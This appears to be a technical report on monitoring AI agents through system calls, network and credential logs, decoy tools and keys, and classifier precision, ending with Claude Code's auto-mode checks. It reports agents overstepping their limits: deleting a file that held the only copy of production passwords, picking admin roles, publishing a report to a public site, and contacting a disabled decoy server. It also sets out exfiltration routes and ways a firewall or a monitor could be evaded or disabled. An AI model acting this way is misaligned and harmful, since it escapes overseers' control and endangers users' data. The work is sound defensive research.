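Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, learned the list from examples instead. They recorded a program's system calls during normal runs, ignored the arguments, and noted which calls followed which within a short window. Suppose a normal run is:

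open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window of four calls, the database records which calls can come one, two and three places after each "open", then does the same for "read", and so on. If a later run has "open" as its fourth call instead of "mmap", four of these pairs are missing from the database. For a run of L calls and a window that looks k places ahead, the number of pairs to check is:

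k × (L − (k + 1)/2)

Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so 4 of 18 pairs, or 22%, are abnormal.

The researchers applied this to sendmail, a widely used mail program. They sent 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many normal situations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, about 1,500 pairs described all of these calls. Successful attacks on sendmail then stood out, with between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs abnormal in a typical run at this window length, depending on the attack. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss some attacks, such as an intruder logging in with someone else's password, because the program would then behave normally.

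Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji reported in a later review, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008), that many of the anomalies they had detected were ordinary faults, such as failed print jobs and bad configurations. They also found that normal behaviour varied widely between sites. Only 29% of the call sequences a printing program produced at MIT also appeared in its profile at the University of New Mexico.

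That variation suggests that a learned profile of an AI agent could be unreliable. Sendmail's code is fixed, so its calls come in a fairly regular order, but an agent may write and run a new script for every task. The arguments to each call also matter more for an agent. A script that reads a source file and one that reads a password file can make exactly the same sequence of calls, differing only in the file name. A written list of forbidden files, programs and destinations is therefore probably a better starting point than a learned sequence.

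Linux can enforce a written list of permitted system calls itself, through a feature called seccomp. The original version, from 2005, limited a process to four kinds of system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a process can now set its own filter on the calls it makes, which is useful because many of the available calls go unused for a process's entire lifetime. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, applies an allow-list filter by default that disables around 44 of more than 300 calls.

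A filter like this adds very little overhead and suits rules such as "never mount a disk". But seccomp filters can't check file names, because they receive only the memory address where the name is stored, so distinguishing a token file from a source file requires a more elaborate mechanism.

### What current host monitors cost

Most recent monitors of this kind for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever a chosen event occurs. An eBPF program can read a file's name and discard irrelevant events before they reach the log. This filtering is important because programs make so many system calls. Even in the 1996 experiment, sendmail averaged more than 13,000 per message.

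*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that follows the agent's process and every process it starts. The monitor also captures the agent's decrypted traffic with its model and tries to match each response with the system calls that come soon afterwards. In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events and merged them into 37, which a second model then classified as an attack.

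*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds rules that the kernel can enforce. A rule can forbid one event, such as deleting anything in a data folder. It can also depend on earlier events, for example by forbidding any process that has read a file of secrets from connecting to the internet. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on tracing causes. Its monitor marks each file the agent writes, so that if an unrelated program reads the file later, the record links that program's actions to the agent.

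All three slow the machine down only slightly:

| Monitor | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | Coding agent explores a repository | 3.4% |
| | Coding agent writes code | 4.9% |
| | Coding agent compiles a repository | 0.4% |
| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | Replay of 68 tool actions, 32 rules | 1.9% |
| | Building the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% |
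| Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues | Bursts of process and file activity, desktop processor | 0.2–1.1% |
| | The same, on a slower ARM processor | 3.5% |

The workloads differ too much to rank the monitors by these figures, and AgentSight's come from only three runs per task. The figures also leave out the resources needed to store the records and to have a person or model read them. But the low numbers make sense, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for its model. With 100 rules loaded, ActPlane raises the typical time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, while one response from the model takes 2 to 10 seconds.

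Asking a model to judge system calls as they happen is much more expensive. AgentBouncer pauses each call and lets it through if it matches one of 60 permitted patterns or an earlier decision. Otherwise, a model decides whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. In a test with 340 attacks, AgentBouncer cut the success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. It also added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each harmless task.

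AgentBouncer's settings include a list of patterns to refuse without consulting the model, which avoids the delay. Joos and Pradel left this list empty so as not to tailor their system to the attacks in the test. A team that knows its agent's role can fill it with patterns for capabilities the role should never need.

### What a tool call leaves out

A tool-call log can miss what a tool does to the machine. In one of AgentBouncer's test cases, the attacker supplied a tool called "validate_patch", which checked the format of a proposed code change but also deleted a system file that holds group passwords. The tool-call log would contain an ordinary request and result, and only the system calls included the deletion.

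Zheng and colleagues measured this gap with ActPlane. They took 38 rules from the instructions that software projects write for coding agents, and had a model produce five records of agent activity for each. Two of the five obeyed the rule. Of the other three, one broke it directly through a tool call, one through a script the agent had written earlier, and one through something hidden in a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three methods that check only tool calls detected 34–40%. Those methods did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but scored close to zero on the hidden ones.

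In the same test, ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 records that obeyed the rules, 17 times because a rule was too broad. Many of those records were deliberately close to violations, so the false positive rate in ordinary work should be lower. After a model revised the rules using the violations they had missed, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is probably optimistic, since the researchers tested the new rules on the violations that had prompted the revision.

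The gap can also extend over time. In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate program on the same machine later read it. The agent's application log stopped at the agent's own work, but Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two designs and two types of processor. This kind of tracking is useful in practice because an agent that can't run a forbidden command itself might leave it in a file that a scheduled job will run overnight.

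However, the host's record also has gaps. Agent-Warden doesn't cover network destinations or some less common ways of reading and writing files. If a tool runs on another company's server, its system calls never appear on the agent's machine. And many rules concern things that system calls don't reveal. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules that 64 popular projects had written for coding agents. The operating system could check 29% of them from a single event and another 16% from a series of events. The rest depended on the contents of files or on how the agent reasoned and wrote.

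### One connection, four records

Suppose the team gives the summariser a third tool, "format_summary", which runs a script to tidy the text. The role now needs this tool, so using it raises no flag. An attacker then tampers with a software package the script relies on. The next time the assistant formats a summary, the script reads the file that holds the assistant's GitHub token and sends the token to collector.example, a server the attacker controls.

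The tool-call log contains a call to "format_summary" with the text of a summary as its argument. The tool is on the list of tools the role needs and the argument is normal, so the call raises no flag.

The system calls show the script's process opening the token file, which is on the never-needed list. The assistant's own software legitimately reads the same file every time it starts, so the rule should name the process as well as the file. The script's process then connects to an unfamiliar address on port 443. If all outside traffic is supposed to go through a proxy, any direct connection is a second reason for a flag.

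At the network layer, collector.example isn't one of the summariser's few permitted destinations, so a firewall that refuses traffic by default blocks the connection and flags it without decrypting anything. A proxy that decrypts traffic would also show that the request contained the token, so the team would know to revoke it immediately.

GitHub's access log shows nothing at this stage because nobody has used the token on GitHub. If the theft succeeds and the attacker starts to read private repositories, the log will record those reads under the summariser's identity. That should raise a flag, but by then the attacker already has some of the code.

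The network layer is the easiest place to catch this connection, but a small change to the attack would defeat a firewall that checks only the destination. The script could upload the stolen token to the attacker's GitHub repository, using the attacker's account. The firewall would allow the connection because GitHub is a permitted destination, and the upload would appear in the attacker's access log rather than the company's. A decrypting proxy could still flag the upload, because the summariser should only read from GitHub. The host monitor could also flag it, because it would have recorded the script opening the token file.

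### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

The monitor's rules and log have to be stored where the agent can't write to them. An agent with a shell can often edit any file that its own software can edit, so neither should be stored under that software's account. Even without an attacker, an overeager agent that keeps being refused might find the setting responsible and turn it off to finish its task.

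Access logs at an outside service and a proxy on a separate machine both avoid most of this problem. A monitor on the agent's own machine needs more privileges than the agent. With ActPlane, a privileged process loads the rules into the kernel before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself later, but can't remove or weaken the ones it started with. AgentBouncer runs in a different container from the agent's tools.

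Both designs assume that the kernel is sound. An agent that gains administrator rights over the whole machine can disable a monitor there, so the records should go to another machine as soon as they are made. That machine can also raise a flag if the records stop arriving.

### Sub-agents and shared accounts

An agent can start sub-agents and hand them parts of its task. If a sub-agent uses the main agent's token, the access log records the sub-agent's actions as the main agent's. That may be enough for an alarm, but it makes precise rules impossible. For example, if one sub-agent needs to run tests and another should only read documentation, a rule for their shared identity would have to let both run tests.

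On the host, a monitor can usually identify which agent did what from the process tree. ActPlane applies separate rules to each branch, and a sub-agent's branch inherits all of its parent's rules. This works if each sub-agent runs as its own process. Some software runs several agents in one process, where the operating system can't distinguish between them, so the tool-call log has to record which agent made each call.

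Process trees can also fail to show which program started an action. When a process ends before the processes it started, Linux assigns them a new parent, often a general system manager. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden may then link an action to the system manager instead of the program that started it.

Network records have a similar problem when several agents share a machine, because all their traffic may seem to come from one address. Giving each agent a separate login to the proxy solves this. Without some way to tell the agents apart, the monitor would have to allow each one everything that any of them needs. Microsoft describes investigations that stall even though the logs are complete, because nobody has settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity or a user's.

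### The cheapest layer for each violation

For an agent with narrow tools, a separate identity and a short list of network destinations are probably the best choice, because both are easy to run and hard for the agent to tamper with. A host monitor becomes worthwhile once the agent can run a shell, scripts or tools that someone else wrote.

| Violation | Cheapest layer that sees it | What it requires |
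|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing another repository with the agent's token | Credentials | A separate identity, and a service that logs reads |
| Use of a stolen token from another computer | Credentials | The same |
| Calling a never-needed tool, or a permitted tool on a forbidden target | Tool calls | A log of arguments as well as names |
| Connecting to an unlisted server | Network | Refusal by default |
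| Uploading data to a permitted site through someone else's account | Network | A proxy that decrypts traffic |
| A script that opens a password file or starts a forbidden program | System calls | A monitor that records file and program names |
| Leaving a file for another program to run later | System calls | Tracking from the file to its later readers |
| Omitting a serious bug from a summary | None of the four | A check of the summary itself |

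## Planting decoy tools and credentials that no task requires

The summariser's never-needed list contains real capabilities that somebody judged no task would require, and that judgement can be wrong. A team can avoid relying on that judgement by adding a decoy to the agent's environment, such as a tool that does nothing or a password that opens nothing. No task can require a decoy, so any use of it is suspicious. Security engineers also call decoys canaries or honeytokens.

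Decoys are most useful for an agent with a broad role, such as a general coding assistant, because few real tools or credentials can be listed as ones it should never need, and a decoy adds one that no task requires.

### Honeytokens

Decoys descend from honeypots, which are computers that exist only to attract intruders. Nobody has a good reason to connect to one, so its owner can treat every connection as a probable attack. In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a security mailing list that accounts and documents could work the same way, and called them "honeytokens". Lance Spitzner (2003) welcomed the suggestion in a reply on the list, and that July he developed it in an essay, *Honeytokens: The Other Honeypot*, which Symantec (2003) published.

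The essay gives the example of a hospital database with thousands of records and hundreds of authorised users. Writing down who may look at which record is hard, and the resulting rules raise many false alarms. The hospital can instead add a fake record for a patient named "John F. Kennedy". An employee who opens it is probably browsing for interesting patients. Spitzner also proposed planting a different fake login in each executive's email. If someone tries one of these logins, the company knows whose mailbox the intruder has been reading.

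Spitzner cautioned that a touched decoy shows only that somebody looked where they had no reason to look. It may have been a thief or just "a confused employee", and the company needs other evidence to find out which. The same caution applies to AI agents, which often use whatever they find while trying to finish a task.

### Honeywords

Ten years later, Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, worked out how likely a decoy is to catch a thief who can't recognise it. They were studying stolen password files. A website usually stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file can hash millions of guesses and look for matches, then log in with the right password in a way that looks normal.

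Juels and Rivest proposed storing k hashes for each user. One belongs to the real password and the other k − 1 belong to false ones, called honeywords. A thief who cracks all k has to choose one to log in with. If they are indistinguishable, then:

chance that the first guess hits a decoy = (k − 1)/k

With their recommended k = 20, this is 19/20, or 95%. Trying several passwords doesn't help the thief, because the first wrong one sets off the alarm.

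The website can't record which password is real, since the thief could steal that record too. A separate server therefore stores the position of each user's real password in the list. When someone logs in with one of the 20 passwords, the website sends that password's position to the separate server, which raises the alarm if the position is wrong. A thief who breaks into only the separate server learns the positions but no passwords.

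The 95% chance of an alarm depends on the decoys being convincing. If a user's real password is "rover1998" and the 19 decoys are random strings, the thief will pick the real one almost every time. Juels and Rivest use ε for the best chance any thief has of picking the real password, so the chance of an alarm is at least 1 − ε. They call a set of k passwords perfectly flat if ε is 1/k, the same as a blind guess.

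Weak decoys can still reveal a large theft. Juels and Rivest suggest that even a 25% chance of an alarm per guess might be enough. A thief who tried ten accounts would then go undetected with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%.

### Decoy tools

The simplest decoy for an agent is an extra entry in its list of tools. When the model calls the decoy, the software that runs the agent flags the call and returns a harmless error.

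In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) added three decoy tools to agents in the AgentDojo benchmark. They chose blatant names, such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", so that an agent that hadn't been hijacked would not call one by accident. They also planted five fake credentials and checked the arguments of real tools against an allow-list, for example of known bank accounts. Together, these measures caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. The allow-list contributed most, firing 120 times in 512 attack runs, compared with 15 times for the decoy tools. A hijacked agent doesn't need a decoy tool to send money if it can use the ordinary transfer tool.

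None of the 485 normal runs triggered a false alarm, which puts the false positive rate below 0.79% at 95% confidence if the runs are independent. But these runs were 97 tasks repeated five times on one model. Applying the rule of three to the 97 tasks instead of the 485 runs gives a much weaker bound of about 3%.

A decoy can also be a whole server of tools. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and read the addresses of their MCP servers from a configuration file. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a fake server that a team can list in this file. Its tools seem to offer credentials for other systems. The team can choose to be alerted when anything connects to the server or only when something calls one of its tools. The alert gives the caller's network address and the tool's name.

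Connecting to a decoy server is weaker evidence than calling one of its tools, because an agent may connect to every listed server at startup just to find out what tools exist. A call means the agent chose a tool and supplied arguments. Zeltser, in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, points out that these arguments often reveal what the caller wanted, such as a particular database table.

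### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a password or access token that looks real but gives access to nothing valuable. A host monitor can raise an alert when a process opens the file containing the key, or the service that issued the key can raise one when somebody tries to use it.

A report that a decoy key was used is stronger evidence than a report that its file was opened, because backup programs and file searches open many files without using what is in them. It also works after the key has left the machine. If a tampered script sends an attacker the summariser's token file with a decoy in it, the attacker may trigger the alert by trying the decoy from another country. The drawback is delay. In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, obormot notes that alerts based on Amazon's cloud logs take minutes to arrive, and describes a tool that responds on the agent's own machine as soon as a program looks up the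 key.

### Marked strings in the context

A model's context is all the text it is given, including its instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Some agents have real passwords in their context, and an attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to repeat them. A team can add decoy passwords to the context and search everything the agent sends out for those exact strings.

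Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype that keeps the real keys out of the context altogether. The software that runs the tools holds them, and the model sees only decoys. They also give a formula for agents whose context does contain real keys. If an attacker picks one string at random from m real keys and d decoys, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β, then:

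chance of an alarm = d/(m + d) × (1 − β)

With one real key, 19 decoys and a perfect detector, this gives the honeyword figure of 95%. If the model sees no real keys, m is zero and only the detector's misses matter. But if the surrounding text reveals which string works, the attacker will choose that one and the decoys are useless.

The prototype's string search raised no false alarms on harmless prompts but caught only 30% of attacks in a test of single requests. An agent can leak a key in an encoded form that a search for the original string won't find. In 50 synthetic conversations where attackers extracted secrets a little at a time, a decoy-based detector caught 6%.

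The prototype also searched only the model's written replies, although agents often send credentials in the arguments of tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend checking the arguments before each call runs. Rassul and Rashid did check them, and their decoy credentials never triggered an alert in the standard tests because the benchmark's agents had no reason to open the files that contained them. The decoys did trigger alerts when the researchers ran attacks aimed at stealing credentials.

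| Decoy | What raises the alert | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool in the agent's own list | A call to the tool | Harm done with the agent's real tools |
| Tool server in a configuration file | A connection, or a call to one of its tools | An agent that never reads the file |
| Key in a file | Opening the file, or an attempt to use the key | Theft of other keys |
| Marked string in the context | The string in a reply or in a tool call's arguments | Encoded or partial copies |

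### Do only attackers touch decoys?

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector with five decoy tools, among them "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". The paper claims that any call to one of them identifies a prompt injection with 100% precision (every such flag is a real attack), because "no benign query path leads to these tool names".

That is an assumption about how honest agents behave, and the paper doesn't test it. The evidence for the detector is 20 unit tests, which check that the code works as intended, and Munirathinam left it out of the paper's benchmark. An overeager agent could also call a decoy without any injection. The detector's second mode is even less certain, because it fires whenever the input text mentions one of the names. If a developer opened an issue about a bug in the "admin_shell" decoy, the summariser would trigger a flag just by reading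 it.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. The target was a mock web service that exports records to anyone with a valid key. Its one deliberate weakness was a debugging page that leaked the real key.

In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside this weakness, including a backup file with a fake key and an old internal interface. The attacker was an agent based on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters. It ignored all the decoys, read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests over about a minute. The same thing happened when the fake interface offered an endless series of pages to explore. There was only one session of each kind, but it seems clear that the agent ignored the decoys because it had found a key that worked and didn't need to keep looking.

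Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the agent was already looking. This second study compared three versions of the debugging page over 20 sessions each, using an even smaller model with 4 billion parameters. The agent knew in advance where to look for the key and where to export the records.

| What the debugging page returned | Sessions with a successful export | Sessions in which the service cut off the attacker |
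|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An error, because the leak was closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak, or hardening, stopped every export by itself. Ghifiardi matched the sessions in sets of three that shared a task and random seed. The version with the decoy did better than the unprotected one in all 20 pairs, and the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^20, or about 2 in a million. The hardened version and the one with the decoy did not differ in any pair.

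Hardening had already reduced the exports to zero, leaving none for the decoy to prevent, so this result doesn't prove that decoys can never prevent harm. The decoy did add information. In 19 of the 20 sessions, the agent tried to use the fake key, and the service identified the agent and blocked its further requests. If the leak had been closed without adding a decoy, the defender would have known only that some client had asked for a missing page. In the remaining session, the agent read the fake key but submitted a different, invalid one and then ran out of turns.

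The third study, on Google's cloud, measured how quickly an alert could take effect. Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid key, so only the alert could stop it. After the attacker logged in to a decoy service, the main service refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

In the fourth study, several attacking agents shared the service with a legitimate one. In one run, the service cut off three attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after giving them the fake key, and the others kept their access. In another run, the legitimate agent lost its access. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page and used the fake key it found there instead.

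A touched decoy doesn't always mean an attack, at least with a small model. That agent's action still deserved a flag, because nobody had authorised it to use a key from a debugging page. But it would be a mistake to count the flag as a prompt injection or to respond as if there were an intruder.

Ghifiardi used one synthetic target with one weakness, and even the larger of the two models was far smaller than those companies deploy. Some attackers also failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the run with the three captured attackers, for example, all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist.

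Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, had ten frontier models attack a test environment in Amazon's cloud. Across 951 runs, they took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of runs, a decoy raised an alert before the attack succeeded, and the median warning came 8 minutes before the attacker's first critical action. Tracebit has a commercial interest in this result, and an attacker exploring an unfamiliar network is more likely to run into decoys than an agent that goes slightly beyond its job. Still, the result suggests that capable models touch decoys when they have to search for a way forward.

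### Where to put them

The best place for a decoy is where an agent would look after its normal route fails. In Anthropic's example, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. A decoy token in one of those files would have caught it. For the summariser, the same reasoning suggests putting decoys in the standard folders for cloud passwords and access tokens on its host machine. As obormot points out, a decoy covers only the place where somebody put it, so an agent that keeps its credentials in an unusual folder needs decoys there too.

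A decoy beside an open weakness may have no effect, as in the first of Ghifiardi's studies. The team should therefore first remove real credentials that the agent doesn't need, then put decoys in their place.

Decoys can also reveal agents that get around a restriction. Thinkst demonstrated this with a coding assistant in an editor whose settings had disabled MCP. The assistant read the configuration file anyway, wrote its own commands to contact the decoy server and listed the server's tools. It then called one at the user's request, which raised the alert.

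### How convincing, and how many

Published recommendations for naming decoys differ, but both can be right because the decoys are in different places. Rassul and Rashid, whose decoys are in the agent's own tool list, want obviously malicious names. An honest agent reads that list during every task, so a tempting but plausible name there will sooner or later cause a false alarm. Zeltser recommends names that sound like real internal services, such as "secrets_vault_read", because generic ones look like bait. Those decoys are on a server that the agent's own software ignores, so they can have tempting names without the same risk of false alarms.

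Fake keys should match the real ones in format and naming. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) compared 32 fake credentials made from generic templates with 32 that used an organisation's own service names and web addresses. The tailored ones scored 0.78 for believability and the generic ones 0.58. But the scoring formula gives credit for organisation-specific terms, and its "human acceptance" component is calculated without human judges. The advice is sensible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. A capable agent may recognise even a careful decoy and avoid it, so an unused decoy doesn't prove that the agent is behaving well.

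More decoys raise the chance that an agent picks one, but each adds less than the last. If an agent picks one key at random from a set with one real key, four decoys give an 80% chance of catching it, nine give 90% and 19 give 95%. Extra keys in a file have almost no downside, but every extra tool takes up space in the agent's context and gives an honest agent another chance to pick the wrong tool.

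The number of decoys matters more when an agent has legitimate access to many similar things. Suppose a coding assistant can read all 50 of its user's repositories, and a planted instruction makes it copy eight repositories at random. One decoy repository among 51 would catch it 16% of the time, and five among 55 would catch it 56% of the time. If the instruction made it copy everything, one decoy would be enough.

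### Changing them regularly

A decoy becomes less convincing with age. Tracebit warns that a key last used six months ago can stand out from the active keys around it. The team should replace a decoy once an attacker has triggered it and avoid the default names of any published tool.

Creating new decoys for each run is better still. Tracebit does this for GitHub's automated jobs by placing unique fake credentials in each job's environment. If somebody tries to use one, the alert identifies the repository, workflow and run that leaked it. This is the same idea as Spitzner's separate logins for each executive. It also solves part of the problem of shared accounts, because two sub-agents sharing an identity can have different decoys, which lets the team tell which of them leaked a key.

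### Keeping honest agents away from the bait

A decoy MCP server will raise a false alarm in every session if the agent's own software connects to it at startup. Thinkst and Zeltser therefore advise listing the server in the configuration file but leaving it disabled for the legitimate agent. The file still works as bait for anyone who reads it and goes looking for tools.

The agent's instructions should never mention the decoy keys, and nothing in the surrounding files should suggest that the keys are useful for ordinary work. If several developers share the machine, one of them may find a fake key and try it for a real task, so a dedicated machine for the agent is safer. Security scanners and backup jobs may also open the files that hold the keys, but the team can exclude those known processes from the alert.

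Giving the agent a working credential of its own also helps, although Ghifiardi's legitimate agent had one and still chose the fake one. Before turning on any automatic response, the team should run the agent on a wide range of normal tasks with the decoys in place. If the agent touches a decoy, either the decoy is badly placed or named, or the agent needs clearer instructions.

### Responding to a touched decoy

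An honest agent may have touched the decoy, so the automatic response should be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's service blocked only the client that used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. Such a pause interrupts a real attack and gives a person time to look at what the agent had just read. A false alarm delays the agent by only 15 minutes.

Juels and Rivest listed responses of varying severity to a login that uses a honeyword. The system can raise a silent alarm and let the login proceed, record the user's activity in more detail, move the user to a fake copy of the system, or lock the account until its owner sets a new password. A silent alarm suits an agent that can only read public issues, since letting it run for a few more minutes under watch does little harm, but it would be reckless for an agent that can move money.

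An automatic block stops every agent that shares the blocked address or account, so it works best when each agent has its own identity. Alerts may contain text that an attacker wrote. Zeltser recommends cleaning the recorded arguments before passing them on, which is especially important if another AI agent reads the alerts.

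## Handling false alarms and choosing a response

Almost everything an agent does is legitimate, so a monitor that is rarely wrong about a single action can still raise mostly false alarms. The monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, should help determine whether a flag pages an engineer, stops the agent or is only logged.

### The base rate

Precision depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all actions that are violations. The miss rate, m, is the share of violations that the monitor doesn't flag, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of legitimate actions that it does. Correctly flagged violations make up b(1 − m) of all actions and false alarms make up (1 − b)f, so:

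precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, ten of which are violations. The company could use a general classifier, a model that reads each call and judges whether it is acceptable. Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for the classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code. The company could instead flag only calls that use a capability on a never-needed list. Assume this rule flags one legitimate call in a million and catches three of the ten violations, because the other seven use capabilities that aren't on the list.

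| In a million calls with ten violations | General classifier | Never-needed rule (assumed rates) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
| Miss rate | 17% | 70% |
| Violations flagged | About 8 | 3 |
| False alarms | About 4,000 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 75% |

Reviewing the classifier's flags at two minutes each would take about 133 hours, or 16 hours for every violation found. Reviewing the rule's four flags would take eight minutes. But the rule misses seven violations and the classifier misses about two, so the rule is a poor replacement for the classifier if there is no other monitoring.

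Cutting false positives improves precision far more than cutting misses. Halving the classifier's miss rate would raise its precision from 0.21% to only 0.23%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 0.41%. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 120,000 legitimate calls.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer logs. In his example, a small network with a couple of dozen users might produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore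 such a detector. Research he cited on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, re-examined the argument and found that it still applied.

The assumed error rate of one in a million is hard to verify. By the rule of three, a team would need to see about three million legitimate calls without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. If the detection rule actually flagged one legitimate call in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms for its three hits, and its precision would fall from 75% to 23%. That would still be about a hundred times the classifier's precision.

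The base rate also depends on what the team counts as a violation. A flag on an overeager agent is a false alarm if the team is looking only for attacks, but correct if it wants to know about every step outside the role. Overeager actions are probably much more common than attacks, so a monitor will have higher precision under the broader definition.

### Why honest agents trip flags

Honest agents mostly get flagged for working around errors or choosing stronger tools than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case of each that the classifier stopped inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Decoys can also catch honest agents.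 Ghifiardi found that a legitimate agent used a fake key even though it had a working one.

Six of the eleven models Yang and colleagues tested often chose needlessly powerful tools in simulated scenarios, and the rate varied widely by kind of tool. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, needlessly chose a tool that skipped a safety check in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered one, and a tool with administrator rights in 42.4%. The rate was only 13.1% for tools that affected more users or systems than the task required. Infrastructure work, such as finding out why a server has failed, produced some of the highest rates. A team whose agent maintains servers should therefore expect more of these flags than a team whose agent answers billing questions.

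Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its needless use of powerful tools. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, the rate of needless use fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at needless use worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. Instructing models to prefer low-privilege tools also helped, but less once those tools started to fail.

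Most teams that deploy agents can't retrain the model, but they can change the text it is given. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' scenarios on eight models with each tool's privilege level added to its description. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed over-privileged choices, and the agent still used a powerful tool after trying the ordinary ones. Having the agent's software retry temporary failures automatically may therefore help, since most of them would never reach the model.

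Clear limits in the request also matter. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents 500 kinds of harmless task and recorded whether they did anything the user hadn't authorised. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the file. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a paragraph stating what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that paragraph.

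The software around the model affected how often agents overstepped even more than the model did. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark that builds on this work, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to tempt agents to overstep, so rates in everyday work should be much lower.

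### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. In auto mode, a second model makes those decisions instead. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, new sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code now start in this mode by default. An action can pass through up to four steps:

1. **Allow-list.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores user rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one that permits every Python command.
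2. **Project files.** The agent can create and edit files in its project folder without a check, because the user can review those changes through version control.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
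4. **Reasoned check.** If the filter votes to block, the classifier considers the same input again, this time reasoning before it answers. This answer is final.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions planted on a web page never reach the classifier. But the classifier also can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made up the name.

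Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check removes about 95% of the filter's false positives, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the filter would have stopped. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the fast filter, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate is probably slightly too low.

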